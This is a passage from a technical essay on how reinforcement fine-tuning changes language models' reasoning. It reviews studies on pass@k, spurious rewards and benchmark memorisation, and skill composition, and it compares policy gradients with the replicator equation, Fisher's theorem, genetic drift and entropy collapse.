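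Yue and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the trained model's responses under the base model, which is the inverse of the geometric average probability the base model gives each token. They found that the responses resemble ones the base model tends to write, though they tested only two problems. Low perplexity also doesn't mean that a given response is likely to appear. At a perplexity of 1.2, a response of 1,000 tokens has a probability of about $10^{-79}$. Each of the base model's own long responses is just as improbable, so this evidence supports a similarity in the style of reasoning.

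### Why large numbers of attempts are hard to interpret

Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that models could guess correctly, and they read the reasoning on some of the hardest problems. On the grade-school benchmark GSM8K, the base model and the trained model each solved 25 such problems. The base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning on 24 of them, and the trained model on 23. On AIME 2024, the base model had valid reasoning on 5 of 6 hard problems and the trained model on 4 of 6. Guessing therefore doesn't explain most of the base models' success in these small samples. Guessing is even less plausible in programming, where a response has to pass a set of tests.

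It is also unclear whether a lower pass@256 means lower ability. Suppose one model solves 90% of problems every time and the rest never, while another solves every problem 2% of the time. With 256 attempts, the second model scores 99.4% and the first 90%, yet few people would call the second the better reasoner. A model that fails a problem 256 times may also still be able to solve it. Cai and colleagues calculate that 256 failures are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success probability of up to 1.2%. A training run with many rollouts could easily find successes at that rate.

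Finally, pass@k counts correct answers and ignores how the model reached them. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied the structure of solutions to Countdown, a game of combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement training, the model could solve problems with more numbers than those it had trained on, and problems whose solutions had tree shapes absent from its training. They argue that pass@k misses this kind of generalisation.

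### Experiments that control the repertoire

Only their developers know exactly what data the Qwen and Llama models were trained on. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by training models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on public data. The data included worked solutions in three recognisable formats: two styles of program code (TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1) and ordinary language. They then fine-tuned the models with PPO on grade-school mathematics problems. The models soon wrote almost entirely in one format, and their accuracy rose most sharply during this shift.

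The format that came to dominate was usually the most accurate one at the start, as simple selection would predict, even if it wasn't the most common. One small model began with 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, and switched to TinyGSM. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, a model with a similar starting mix settled on OpenMathInstruct1, even though its TinyGSM solutions were more accurate at the start, and it finished with lower accuracy than the first model. A one-billion-parameter model settled on ordinary language, its rarest format, although its TinyGSM solutions were also more accurate at the start. Starting frequency and accuracy were therefore not enough to predict the outcome, perhaps because a format can also come to dominate by improving fastest during training.

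Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which strategies a model knew. They used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and an unfamiliar arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at 11 and have scrambled names. Evaluation problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations. Inversion problems give the result and ask for the starting number. The model learned from 2,048 worked examples with two to five operations, which used forward reasoning (applying the operations in order), backward reasoning (undoing them from the end), or a random mixture of both. GRPO then trained it on problems with six to nine operations. The table gives the percentage of such problems that the model solved in one attempt:

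| Strategies taught | Evaluation, before and after GRPO | Inversion, before and after GRPO | All problems, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1 → 99.3 | 10.7 → 11.0 | 58.3 |
| Backward only | 11.9 → 11.6 | 38.9 → 96.0 | 50.8 |
| Both | 64.3 → 97.1 | 27.1 → 94.1 | 95.7 |

Models with one strategy levelled off at about 50 to 60% overall, while models with both reached at least 95%. These learned within about 40 steps to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. No single-strategy model acquired the strategy it lacked. Besides selecting between strategies, reinforcement raised the backward-only model from 39% to 96% on the problems suited to backward reasoning.

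Starting with both strategies was not always enough, because training could fail to make use of them. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues raised the learning rate fivefold (the learning rate sets the size of each weight update), three of the four runs that began with both strategies finished at 51 to 54%.

The repertoire can also include general habits. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, on Countdown. The models began at similarly low accuracy, but after 250 steps of PPO, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the responses: checking intermediate results, abandoning a failing approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before PPO, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama.

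To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write example solutions that used them, then fine-tuned Llama on these before reinforcement. After reinforcement, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples with the same habits but wrong final answers worked just as well. Examples padded to the same length with meaningless filler did not help and left the model at about 30 to 35%, so longer responses alone can't explain the improvement. When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. They also got a Qwen-like improvement by further pretraining Llama on mathematical web text rich in these habits. This is strong evidence that a model's existing habits can determine how much it gains from reinforcement, although it comes from one game and two small models.

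### Improvement without informative rewards

If reinforcement mostly draws on existing abilities, even a poor reward might bring them out. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case in *Spurious Rewards* by assigning rewards at random. They reported that GRPO with these rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards.

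This is surprising because a reward that is independent of the response acts like a baseline, which has no effect on the average gradient. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's clipping. With a clipping limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, which would be above one, but the lower limit stops further reductions once its probability has fallen to 0.72. Random updates therefore tend to favour tokens that are already probable. In this model, they favoured its habit of reasoning in program code.

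Others suspect that the model is recalling benchmark problems it has memorized. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore tested the Qwen model on newly generated calculations. Correct rewards improved it steadily, random rewards gave unstable results, and inverted rewards made its performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that uninformative rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers.

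*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the memory explanation because its training problems don't appear among the listed sources of Qwen's training data. That answers only part of the objection, since the model could also have memorised the test problems. The source of the gains may not be unique to Qwen, though. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The model's accuracy on held-out maths problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%, but only when an instruction to solve a maths problem preceded each string. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

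Some of the improvement may reflect a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several reinforcement learning papers, including that of Shao and colleagues, understated their base models' scores compared with official or standardised evaluations. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a page by the Shao group, reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 19.4% over the default prompt, without any training. The cause of the improvement under random rewards is still unsettled, but it can't be selection for correct answers, because those rewards contain no information about which answers are correct.

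### Evidence that training can go further

In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued that other researchers had stopped training too early. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy, which they periodically replaced with a more recent version. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. But on some mathematics benchmarks, the success rate with many attempts stayed level or fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

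This is the best-known case for new abilities. Krishnamurthy and colleagues found no new strategies in their own experiments, but they cite this as a case where new strategies seem to emerge. However, the starting model had already learned from the outputs of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, so its repertoire was unusually rich for its size. It may also have known how to approach some of the puzzles but failed at the required answer format.

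Reinforcement can also produce something new by combining old skills. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model a set of invented operations on strings of letters. They then used reinforcement on problems that applied one operation to the output of another. The model then solved combinations it had not been trained on, including longer chains. Neither reinforcement on single operations nor imitation of correct solutions to the combined problems produced this ability.

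*Composition-RL* (2026) found a similar effect with mathematics problems in which one answer feeds into the next. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy on three-part problems after reinforcement on two-part problems, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%.

In other experiments, models failed to combine skills. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually couldn't solve problems that needed both, and accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that practice on separate skills may not be enough, while practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained a model directly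 on problems with three to five parts. It improved only if its earlier examples had included two-part problems.

These results conflict less than they seem to. In the successful experiments, reinforcement directly rewarded combining skills, on problems the model could sometimes solve. A model that has never combined two skills will almost always fail to combine five, so nearly every response gets a reward of zero. If Krishnamurthy and colleagues had started reinforcement with two-part problems, their model might have learned to combine skills without examples, but they didn't report testing this.

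### How small steps can lead far

The earlier theorem says that repeatedly imitating successes leads to the best policy among the actions available at the start. For a language model, this restriction excludes almost nothing, since every token has some probability. In practice, training is limited by what turns up in the samples, which changes as training proceeds because each batch comes from the updated model. If each step raises a habit's probability by 5%, 100 steps multiply it by about 130.

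Suppose a hard problem requires three unusual moves, and the model makes each with an independent probability of 0.01. All three appear together in one response in a million, so the full solution would probably not appear even in the 460,800 rollouts of the 450-step run. But if the training set also contains easier problems that each need only one of these moves, training on those could raise each probability to 0.5 without any response to the hard problem earning a reward. The full solution would then appear in one response in eight.

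Selection on standing variation works the same way in organisms that reproduce sexually. If ten genes each have a favourable variant at a frequency of 10%, about one set of genes in ten billion contains all ten variants. Once selection has raised each frequency to 90%, about 35% of sets contain all ten. The population now consists largely of types it almost certainly didn't contain before, although no new mutation has occurred.

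So finding every step of a trained model's reasoning in the base model doesn't show that the base model could have produced the whole solution in practice. But this argument depends on rewards for intermediate steps, because a model rewarded only for complete solutions gets no credit for learning one or two of the steps. Larger models might need fewer intermediate steps, but the reinforcement experiments described here used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they can't settle this.

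### Variants from another population

A population can also gain variants by migration, which biologists call gene flow. The solutions that Claude wrote for the Llama model in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment are a close parallel. Yue and colleagues found a similar effect in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. It stayed well ahead of its base model however many attempts each was given, unlike the models trained only with reinforcement.

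Cai and colleagues combined such imports with reinforcement. They used five starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and sorted training problems by how many attempts each model needed to solve them. In each of three rounds, a teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems. The model had first solved some of these after a little over 32 attempts, and the others were just beyond the limit of 256 attempts. The model imitated the teacher's solutions and then trained with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

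Averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, the success rate with 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed a test problem, but failed on 38 that the base models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved. The two AIME benchmarks have only 30 problems each, but each counts as much as MATH500 in the average. On MATH500 alone, the gain was about 5.5 points.

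Some of the base scores are suspiciously low. A Qwen3 model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 solved only 15.2% of MATH500 in one attempt, which suggests that many responses were cut off or had the wrong format. The model may therefore have already been able to work out some of the newly solved problems, but not to answer them in an acceptable form. Cai and colleagues also both added the teacher's solutions and changed which problems they trained on, so the comparison with ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning can't separate the two effects. Giving the ordinary version the same few dozen solutions would show how much of the improvement came from them.

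## How scoring changes the frequency of behaviours

A base model often has several ways of responding to a prompt, and training changes how often it uses each one. Biologists have a standard equation for this kind of change. If the list of behaviours is fixed, we can compare that equation with the policy gradient term by term.

### The replicator equation

Suppose a model has $n$ behaviours available on one prompt. Behaviour $i$ has a share $p_i$, the probability that the model uses it, and earns $r_i$ on average. The average reward over all behaviours is $\bar r = \sum_i p_i r_i$. The replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978 to study contests between animals, is

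$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

In biology, $r_i$ is the fitness of type $i$. The share $p_i$ appears on the right-hand side of the equation because a type with more members has more offspring. A type's share grows if its fitness is above average and shrinks if it is below. The logarithm of the ratio $p_i/p_j$ changes at the rate $r_i - r_j$, regardless of the other types.

For example, suppose a model answers a multiplication problem by guessing (share 0.90), by rounding the numbers and estimating (0.09), or by working through the digits (0.01). Only working through the digits gives the right answer, so the rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and the average reward is 0.01. Under the replicator equation, the share of answers that work through the digits rises at a rate of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 per unit of time, while guessing and estimating each lose 1% of their share. A unit of time is many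 small training steps, such as 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01.

### The extra factor in the ordinary gradient

A language model turns numerical scores, or logits, into probabilities with the softmax function. Applied to the list of behaviours, it is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the score of behaviour $i$. Differentiating this shows how the shares respond when the scores change:

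$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\Big(\frac{dz_i}{dt} - \sum_j p_j \frac{dz_j}{dt}\Big)$$

Policy-gradient training moves each score along the gradient of the average reward, which is

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

This already looks like the replicator equation, but it describes the scores, and we still have to convert it into shares. Putting it into the previous formula gives

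$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\Big(p_i(r_i-\bar r) - \sum_j p_j^2\,(r_j-\bar r)\Big)$$

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compare the two equations and point out the additional factor of $p_i$ in front of the advantage. Rarity therefore counts twice. The model seldom samples a rare behaviour, and when a success does raise its score, the share hardly responds, because a given change in score multiplies a small number. The example shows how large the effect is:

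| Behaviour | Share | Reward | Rate under the replicator equation | Rate under the ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.90 | 0 | −0.0090 | −0.00083 |
| Estimating | 0.09 | 0 | −0.0009 | +0.00065 |
| Working it out | 0.01 | 1 | +0.0099 | +0.00018 |

Working the answer out is the only behaviour that succeeds, and it grows about 55 times more slowly under the ordinary gradient than under the replicator equation. Estimating never earns a reward, but under the ordinary gradient it grows more than three times as fast as working the answer out. This happens because the gradient lowers the score of guessing ten times as much as the score of estimating, and estimating picks up most of the probability that guessing loses. Under the replicator equation, estimating couldn't grow, because its reward is below average.

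*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical treatment of GRPO, describes training with an error-free grader as "pure selection", which shifts probability from below-average to above-average types. This is correct for each group as a whole, but an individual member of the below-average group can still grow for a while. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, but this doesn't change the result. With a large group of responses, the division would multiply all three rates in the last column by about ten, so the successful behaviour would rise at 0.0018 and estimating would still rise faster.

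The slowdown depends on the behaviour's share, so a single increase in the learning rate cannot offset it at every share. With two behaviours whose rewards differ by 1, the better one's share $x$ grows at the rate $x(1-x)$ under the replicator equation. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, derive the corresponding rate for REINFORCE, which is proportional to $2x^2(1-x)^2$. Solving both equations shows that the better behaviour needs 4.6 units of time to grow from a share of 0.01 to one half under the replicator equation, and 54 under REINFORCE. From 0.0001, it needs 9.2 and about 5,000. Making the behaviour a hundred times rarer therefore doubles the time needed under the replicator equation and multiplies it by more than 90 under REINFORCE.

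Hennes and colleagues use a simple guessing game to show that a policy-gradient learner can be slow to return to an action it has made rare. The learner earns a point for matching the opponent's choice of heads or tails and loses a point otherwise. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, so the learner rarely plays tails by the time of the switch. When they added a third action that always loses, the learner's shortfall compared with always playing tails grew in proportion to the length of the game. An algorithm called Hedge, which adds each action's payoff directly to that action's score, had a constant shortfall however long the game lasted.

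### The natural gradient

The ordinary gradient measures the size of an update by how much the scores change, while the natural gradient uses the KL divergence between the old and new probability distributions. Measured by KL divergence, adding 0.1 to the score of a behaviour with a share of 0.5 changes the distribution about 25 times as much as doing the same for one with a share of 0.01. The natural gradient can therefore change the scores of rare behaviours much more for the same change in the distribution.

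Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, give a short derivation. For small changes, a matrix called the Fisher information measures the divergence. For a softmax over a list it is $F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, and multiplying it by the vector of rewards gives exactly the ordinary gradient:

$$\nabla_z \bar r = F r$$

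The natural gradient undoes this multiplication, so $dz_i/dt = r_i$, apart from a constant that is the same for every score and does not affect the softmax. Substituting this into the formula for the shares gives $dp_i/dt = p_i(r_i - \bar r)$, which is exactly the replicator equation.

Mathematical biologists arrived separately at the same way of measuring distance between populations, which they call the Shahshahani metric. *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009) presents the theorem that the replicator equation follows the steepest ascent under this metric. For a fixed list of behaviours, selection and the policy gradient therefore climb the same average reward but measure the size of a step differently.

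Hennes and colleagues turned the result into an algorithm, Neural Replicator Dynamics (NeuRD), by changing one line of the policy gradient so that each score moves by its advantage without being multiplied by $p_i$. They proved that NeuRD applies the natural gradient at the softmax and the ordinary gradient in the rest of the network. They then compared it with the policy gradient in two simplified forms of poker and the bidding game Goofspiel, using small neural networks and 40 random starting points. During training, they reversed the sign of the rewards. NeuRD approached the equilibrium faster in all three games and finished closer to it.

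These are small games in which the best action keeps changing, and a slow response to rare actions does the most harm when that happens. NeuRD also needs an estimated value for every available action, which is possible for a handful of poker moves but not for every response a language model might write. An algorithm that works from samples can get the same average update by dividing each sampled reward by the behaviour's probability, but then a single success by a very rare behaviour produces an enormous update.

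### Filtering as selection in generations

Rejection sampling reaches the replicator equation without any of this geometry. Suppose a model solves a kind of problem by mental arithmetic 90% of the time, with a success rate of 0.2, and by written working 10% of the time, with a success rate of 0.6. Out of 1,000 responses, 900 use mental arithmetic and 180 of those are right, while 100 use written working and 60 of those are right. The filter keeps 240 responses, a quarter of which use written working. If training makes the model reproduce the filtered set perfectly, the new shares are 75% and 25%. They follow the same reward-weighted rule as the target for a reused batch, the replicator equation in discrete generations:

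$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\, r_i}{\bar r}$$

Each round triples the odds in favour of written working, because its success rate is three times as high:

| Round | Mental arithmetic | Written working | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 10% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 0.50 |

This formula is also Bayes' rule, with the old shares as the prior and the success rates as the likelihoods. If a response passed the filter, there is a 25% probability that it used written working, and the trained model uses written working with that same probability. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) develops this connection for the continuous equation too.

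Imitation matches the replicator equation exactly only if it continues until the model reproduces the filtered set. The first step is still the ordinary gradient, because it changes each score in proportion to $p_i' - p_i = p_i(r_i - \bar r)/\bar r$. The factor $p_i$ makes this change small for rare behaviours.

Adding the same bonus to every response also changes the result of filtering by raw reward, though it has no effect in the continuous equation. Suppose the grader gives every response an extra point for correct formatting, and the developer keeps or weights responses in proportion to reward. The average rewards are now 1.2 without written working and 1.6 with it, so each round multiplies the odds of written working by only 1.33. After three rounds its share is about 21% instead of 75%. An equal bonus has no effect under a different discrete rule, which multiplies each share by $e^{\eta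 r_i}$, where $\eta$ sets the step size, and then rescales the shares to add up to one. *Rate or Fate?* derives this rule by maximising reward with a KL penalty for leaving the current policy, and shows that it approaches the replicator equation as the steps become small.

### Average reward and Fisher's theorem

We can work out how fast a population improves from how much its members differ. The average reward changes as the shares do, so under the replicator equation

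$$\frac{d\bar r}{dt} = \sum_i r_i \frac{dp_i}{dt} = \sum_i p_i r_i (r_i - \bar r) = \sum_i p_i (r_i-\bar r)^2$$

The last expression is the variance of the reward between behaviours. In the multiplication example it is 0.0099, the same as the rate at which the successful behaviour's share grows, because that share equals the average reward.

This is a simple form of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher stated in 1930. Fisher's version equates the increase in average fitness due to selection with the additive genetic variance in fitness, the part that sexual reproduction passes on reliably. When training copies a fixed list of behaviours perfectly, all the variance between them counts. The Price equation covers imperfect copying. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* argues that Fisher's theorem is a mathematical and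 statistical fact that happens to model evolution. The theorem should therefore hold for any process with this form, so finding it in reinforcement fine-tuning isn't separate evidence that training resembles biology.

Under the filtering rule, the average reward rises each round by the variance in reward between behaviours divided by the current average. At the start, the variance between mental and written arithmetic is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.4² = 0.0144, and dividing by 0.24 gives 0.06, which is the observed rise from 0.24 to 0.30. The variance between individual responses is much larger, at 0.18, because each earns 0 or 1 and 24% succeed. Most of that variance is luck within each method, which doesn't contribute to the increase. If we treated each complete response as its own type, and its reward were always the same, the full 0.18 would count. The amount of selection in a training step therefore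 depends partly on how we divide responses into types.

Under the ordinary gradient, average reward rises at the rate $\sum_i p_i^2 (r_i-\bar r)^2$. In the multiplication example, this rate is 0.00018 instead of 0.0099. Average reward still never falls, as long as the steps are small and the rewards are fixed.

The second condition matters in biology, where a type's fitness often depends on which other types are common. *Natural Gradient Ascent in Evolutionary Games* (2022) shows that the replicator equation still climbs a hill in such cases if all the fitnesses are derivatives of a single function. Rock-paper-scissors doesn't meet this condition, and the shares of the three strategies cycle indefinitely. In fine-tuning, rewards are fixed when a program checks answers against a key, but they depend on the model's other responses when a grader compares each response with another one from the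 same model. The average win rate is then always 50%, however much the responses improve.

### Luck and finite steps

The equations so far describe average changes over infinitely small steps. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved in 1997 that a simple model of trial-and-error learning follows the replicator equation in that limit. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, restates their theorem. After a behaviour earns a reward $u$ between 0 and 1, its share moves a fraction $\alpha u$ of the way towards 1, and the other shares shrink in proportion. Behaviour $i$ gains when the learner uses it and loses when another behaviour earns a reward, so its average change is

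$$\alpha\Big(p_i r_i (1-p_i) - \sum_{j\neq i} p_j r_j\, p_i\Big) = \alpha\, p_i (r_i - \bar r)$$

The softmax makes rare behaviours grow more slowly than they do under this rule. With $\alpha = 0.1$, one success raises a behaviour's share from 0.01 to 0.109 under this rule. A REINFORCE step on softmax scores, with the same learning rate and no baseline, raises it to only 0.012.

The theorem holds over any fixed period as the learning rate tends to zero, so it doesn't guarantee the right outcome in the long run at an ordinary learning rate. Since every reward makes the behaviour that earned it more common, a lucky run of successes by mental arithmetic could make written working so rare that the learner never tries it again.

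Fabbricatore and Palyulin (2022), in *Gradient dynamics in reinforcement learning*, studied the effect of finite steps on the natural policy gradient with two actions and noisy rewards. They expanded the average change and the random variation in powers of the learning rate $\alpha$. The largest term in the average change is the replicator equation, multiplied by $\alpha$. The next term is proportional to $\alpha^2$ and pushes each action's share away from 0 and 1. The random variation resembles genetic drift, the chance fluctuation of gene frequencies in a finite population. They compare the result with an equation by the geneticist Motoo Kimura that combines selection, mutation and drift, and give their terms the same names.

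The comparison with genetic drift is close. In Kimura's equation, drift is inversely proportional to population size, so matching that formula to the one for learning gives an effective population size for learning. With a learning rate of $\alpha = 0.01$, average rewards of +1 and −1, a standard deviation of 1 and equal shares, the effective population size is 10,000, and halving the learning rate quadruples it.

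The "mutation" term is a weaker match, because no new behaviour appears. The term comes from the shape of the softmax. If a behaviour has a share of 0.01, noise that adds 1 to its score raises the share to about 0.027, and noise that subtracts 1 lowers it to about 0.004. The average of the two is 0.015, so noise that averages to zero in the scores still raises the average share of a rare behaviour. In the same example, when the better action has a share of 0.05, this term adds about a tenth to the effect of selection. The formula becomes unreliable for shares near or below the learning rate, because a single natural-gradient step can then change the score too much for the expansion to hold.

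### Behaviours that are equally good

Under the replicator equation, the ratio between two behaviours changes only if their rewards differ. Two equally good methods that start at a ratio of two to one stay at that ratio while they displace a worse one. Ideal filtering also preserves the ratio. But Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under the ordinary softmax gradient, whichever of the best behaviours starts out more common keeps growing relative to the others.

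Their proof uses the quantities $v_i = e^{-z_i}$. For two behaviours with equal rewards, the difference between their $v$ values stays constant while both values shrink, so the ratio between them grows. Suppose method A has a share of 20%, method B has 10%, both always succeed, and the remaining 70% of responses are wrong. The shares then develop as follows:

| Wrong responses | A and B under the replicator equation | A and B under the ordinary gradient |
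|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% and 10% | 20% and 10% |
| 10% | 60% and 30% | 75% and 15% |
| 1% | 66% and 33% | 92.5% and 6.5% |

Barzdukas and colleagues leave open whether A's share approaches 100%, but in this example it does. The gradient's changes to the scores always sum to zero, so the product of the $v$ values is constant. As the wrong behaviour disappears, its $v$ grows without limit, so the product of the other two must shrink to zero. B's $v$ can't fall below the constant difference between it and A's $v$, so A's $v$ must shrink to zero, and A's share therefore approaches 100%. The grader rewards A and B equally, so A's lead over B is not selection in Lewontin's sense, which requires a difference in fitness.

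### From a list to a language model

All of this assumes one prompt, a fixed list of behaviours, and a separate score for each behaviour that training can change without affecting the others. Barzdukas and colleagues tested how well these assumptions describe an actual network. They taught Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, to imitate twenty invented characters. Each character gave its name at the start of every answer, answered questions under three of six labels, and refused the rest. After this training, the model spread its probability over the characters. The researchers then used GRPO to reward correct answers on three of the labels, and the probability of the one character who answered all three rose to nearly 100%.

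In a second experiment, the model reasoned in either English or Chinese. Only Chinese reasoning led to answers on the rewarded questions. GRPO raised the share of Chinese reasoning on those questions from 42% to 97%, although the grader scored only the final answer.

Both results fit the selection picture, but the experiments satisfied its assumptions unusually well. The model picked a name or a language near the start, and the rest of the response followed from that choice, so training mostly had to adjust a softmax over a short list. The probability of an ordinary response depends on thousands of separate token choices, each with its own softmax, rather than on one early choice.

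Dividing a response into tokens changes the speed of learning. Suppose only one response earns a reward, and its probability is 0.01. If it depends on one choice between two tokens, its probability rises at a rate of 0.00020 under the ordinary gradient. If it depends on two such choices, each with a probability of 0.1, the rate is 0.00032. The replicator equation gives 0.0099 in both cases, because it does not depend on how the model produces a behaviour. The figure of 55 is therefore specific to the example. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients, which can offset part of the slowdown.

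The replicator equation would treat each prompt as a separate population with its own list of scores. A network computes the scores for all prompts from the same weights, so rewarding a behaviour on one prompt also changes its frequency on others, and the correspondence with the replicator equation is no longer exact. A full natural gradient would come as close to the equation as the weights permit, but for a model with a billion weights, its Fisher matrix would have $10^{18}$ entries.

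## How selection uses up variety, and what keeps it

Under the replicator equation, average reward rises at a rate equal to the variance in reward between behaviours. Selection reduces that variance by making the better behaviours common, so improvement must slow down unless something adds new variation. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a success rate of $p$ on a prompt, the variance in reward between individual responses is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a success rate of one half and about 0.01 at 99%.

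In GRPO the slowdown comes later and more abruptly, because dividing by the standard deviation gives even a single failure among eight responses a large coefficient. Once all eight succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero. At a success rate of 99%, only about 8% of groups of eight contain both outcomes. The other groups take just as much computation to generate but contribute nothing to the reward gradient. Developers often replace them with groups from other prompts, but this doesn't restore the training signal from prompts the model already solves.

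### Sweeps and the balance with mutation

Geneticists call the rapid spread of a favoured variant a selective sweep. John Maynard Smith and John Haigh showed in 1974 that a sweep also removes variation at neighbouring places on the chromosome. A new favourable mutation arises on one chromosome, and the DNA around it spreads along with it, whether or not it is useful. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2025) describes the same effect in a mathematical model of evolution, where selection on a trait can strongly reduce variation at a linked gene that has no influence on fitness.

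Something similar happens in a rollout, because all its tokens get the same credit. If the only correct response to a prompt happens to begin with "Let's see", the update makes that opening more likely too. Over many rollouts the effect averages out, as long as the phrase is equally common among successes and failures. Sexual reproduction does something comparable by gradually separating a favoured variant from its original neighbours.

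Sweeps don't leave natural populations uniform, because mutation keeps producing variants, including harmful ones. Suppose copying errors create a harmful variant at a rate $\mu$ per generation, and its carriers leave a fraction $s$ fewer offspring. While its share $q$ is small, mutation adds about $\mu$ to the share each generation and selection removes about $sq$, so the two balance at

$$q = \frac{\mu}{s}$$

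With $\mu = 10^{-6}$ and $s = 0.01$, the variant persists at a frequency of one in ten thousand. Plain policy-gradient training has no equivalent of $\mu$, so nothing stops the share of an inferior behaviour from falling indefinitely, although the softmax keeps it above zero.

### Entropy and reward

The usual measure of variety in a policy is its entropy, the average of $-\log \pi$ over the tokens it samples. Entropy is zero if the model always chooses the same token and 0.69 if it chooses evenly between two. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracked entropy in 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters during training on mathematics or programming, without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. Entropy dropped steeply at the start and then declined towards zero, while accuracy rose steeply and then levelled off.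 On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. Researchers call this pattern entropy collapse.

Cui and colleagues found that one formula fitted all of their runs:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here $R$ is accuracy on test problems, $H$ is entropy, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that depend on the model and the training data. Predicted accuracy reaches its ceiling of $b - a$ at zero entropy. For the Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

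Whether the loss of entropy causes the gain in accuracy is less clear. When entropy is well below 1, $e^H$ is close to $1 + H$, so the formula is nearly a straight line, and two quantities that change quickly and level off together will often fit a straight line. Cui and colleagues caution that the relation may not be universal. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) provide a counterexample in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that applied whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy dipped and then stayed near that level, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of the same model trained without the bonus. The correlation between entropy and accuracy during training also depended on the benchmark, ranging from −0.89 for programming to +0.63 for following instructions.

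Cui and colleagues also explain when entropy should fall. For a small natural-gradient step of size $\eta$, its change is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\, \mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi(y|x),\, A(y)\big)$$

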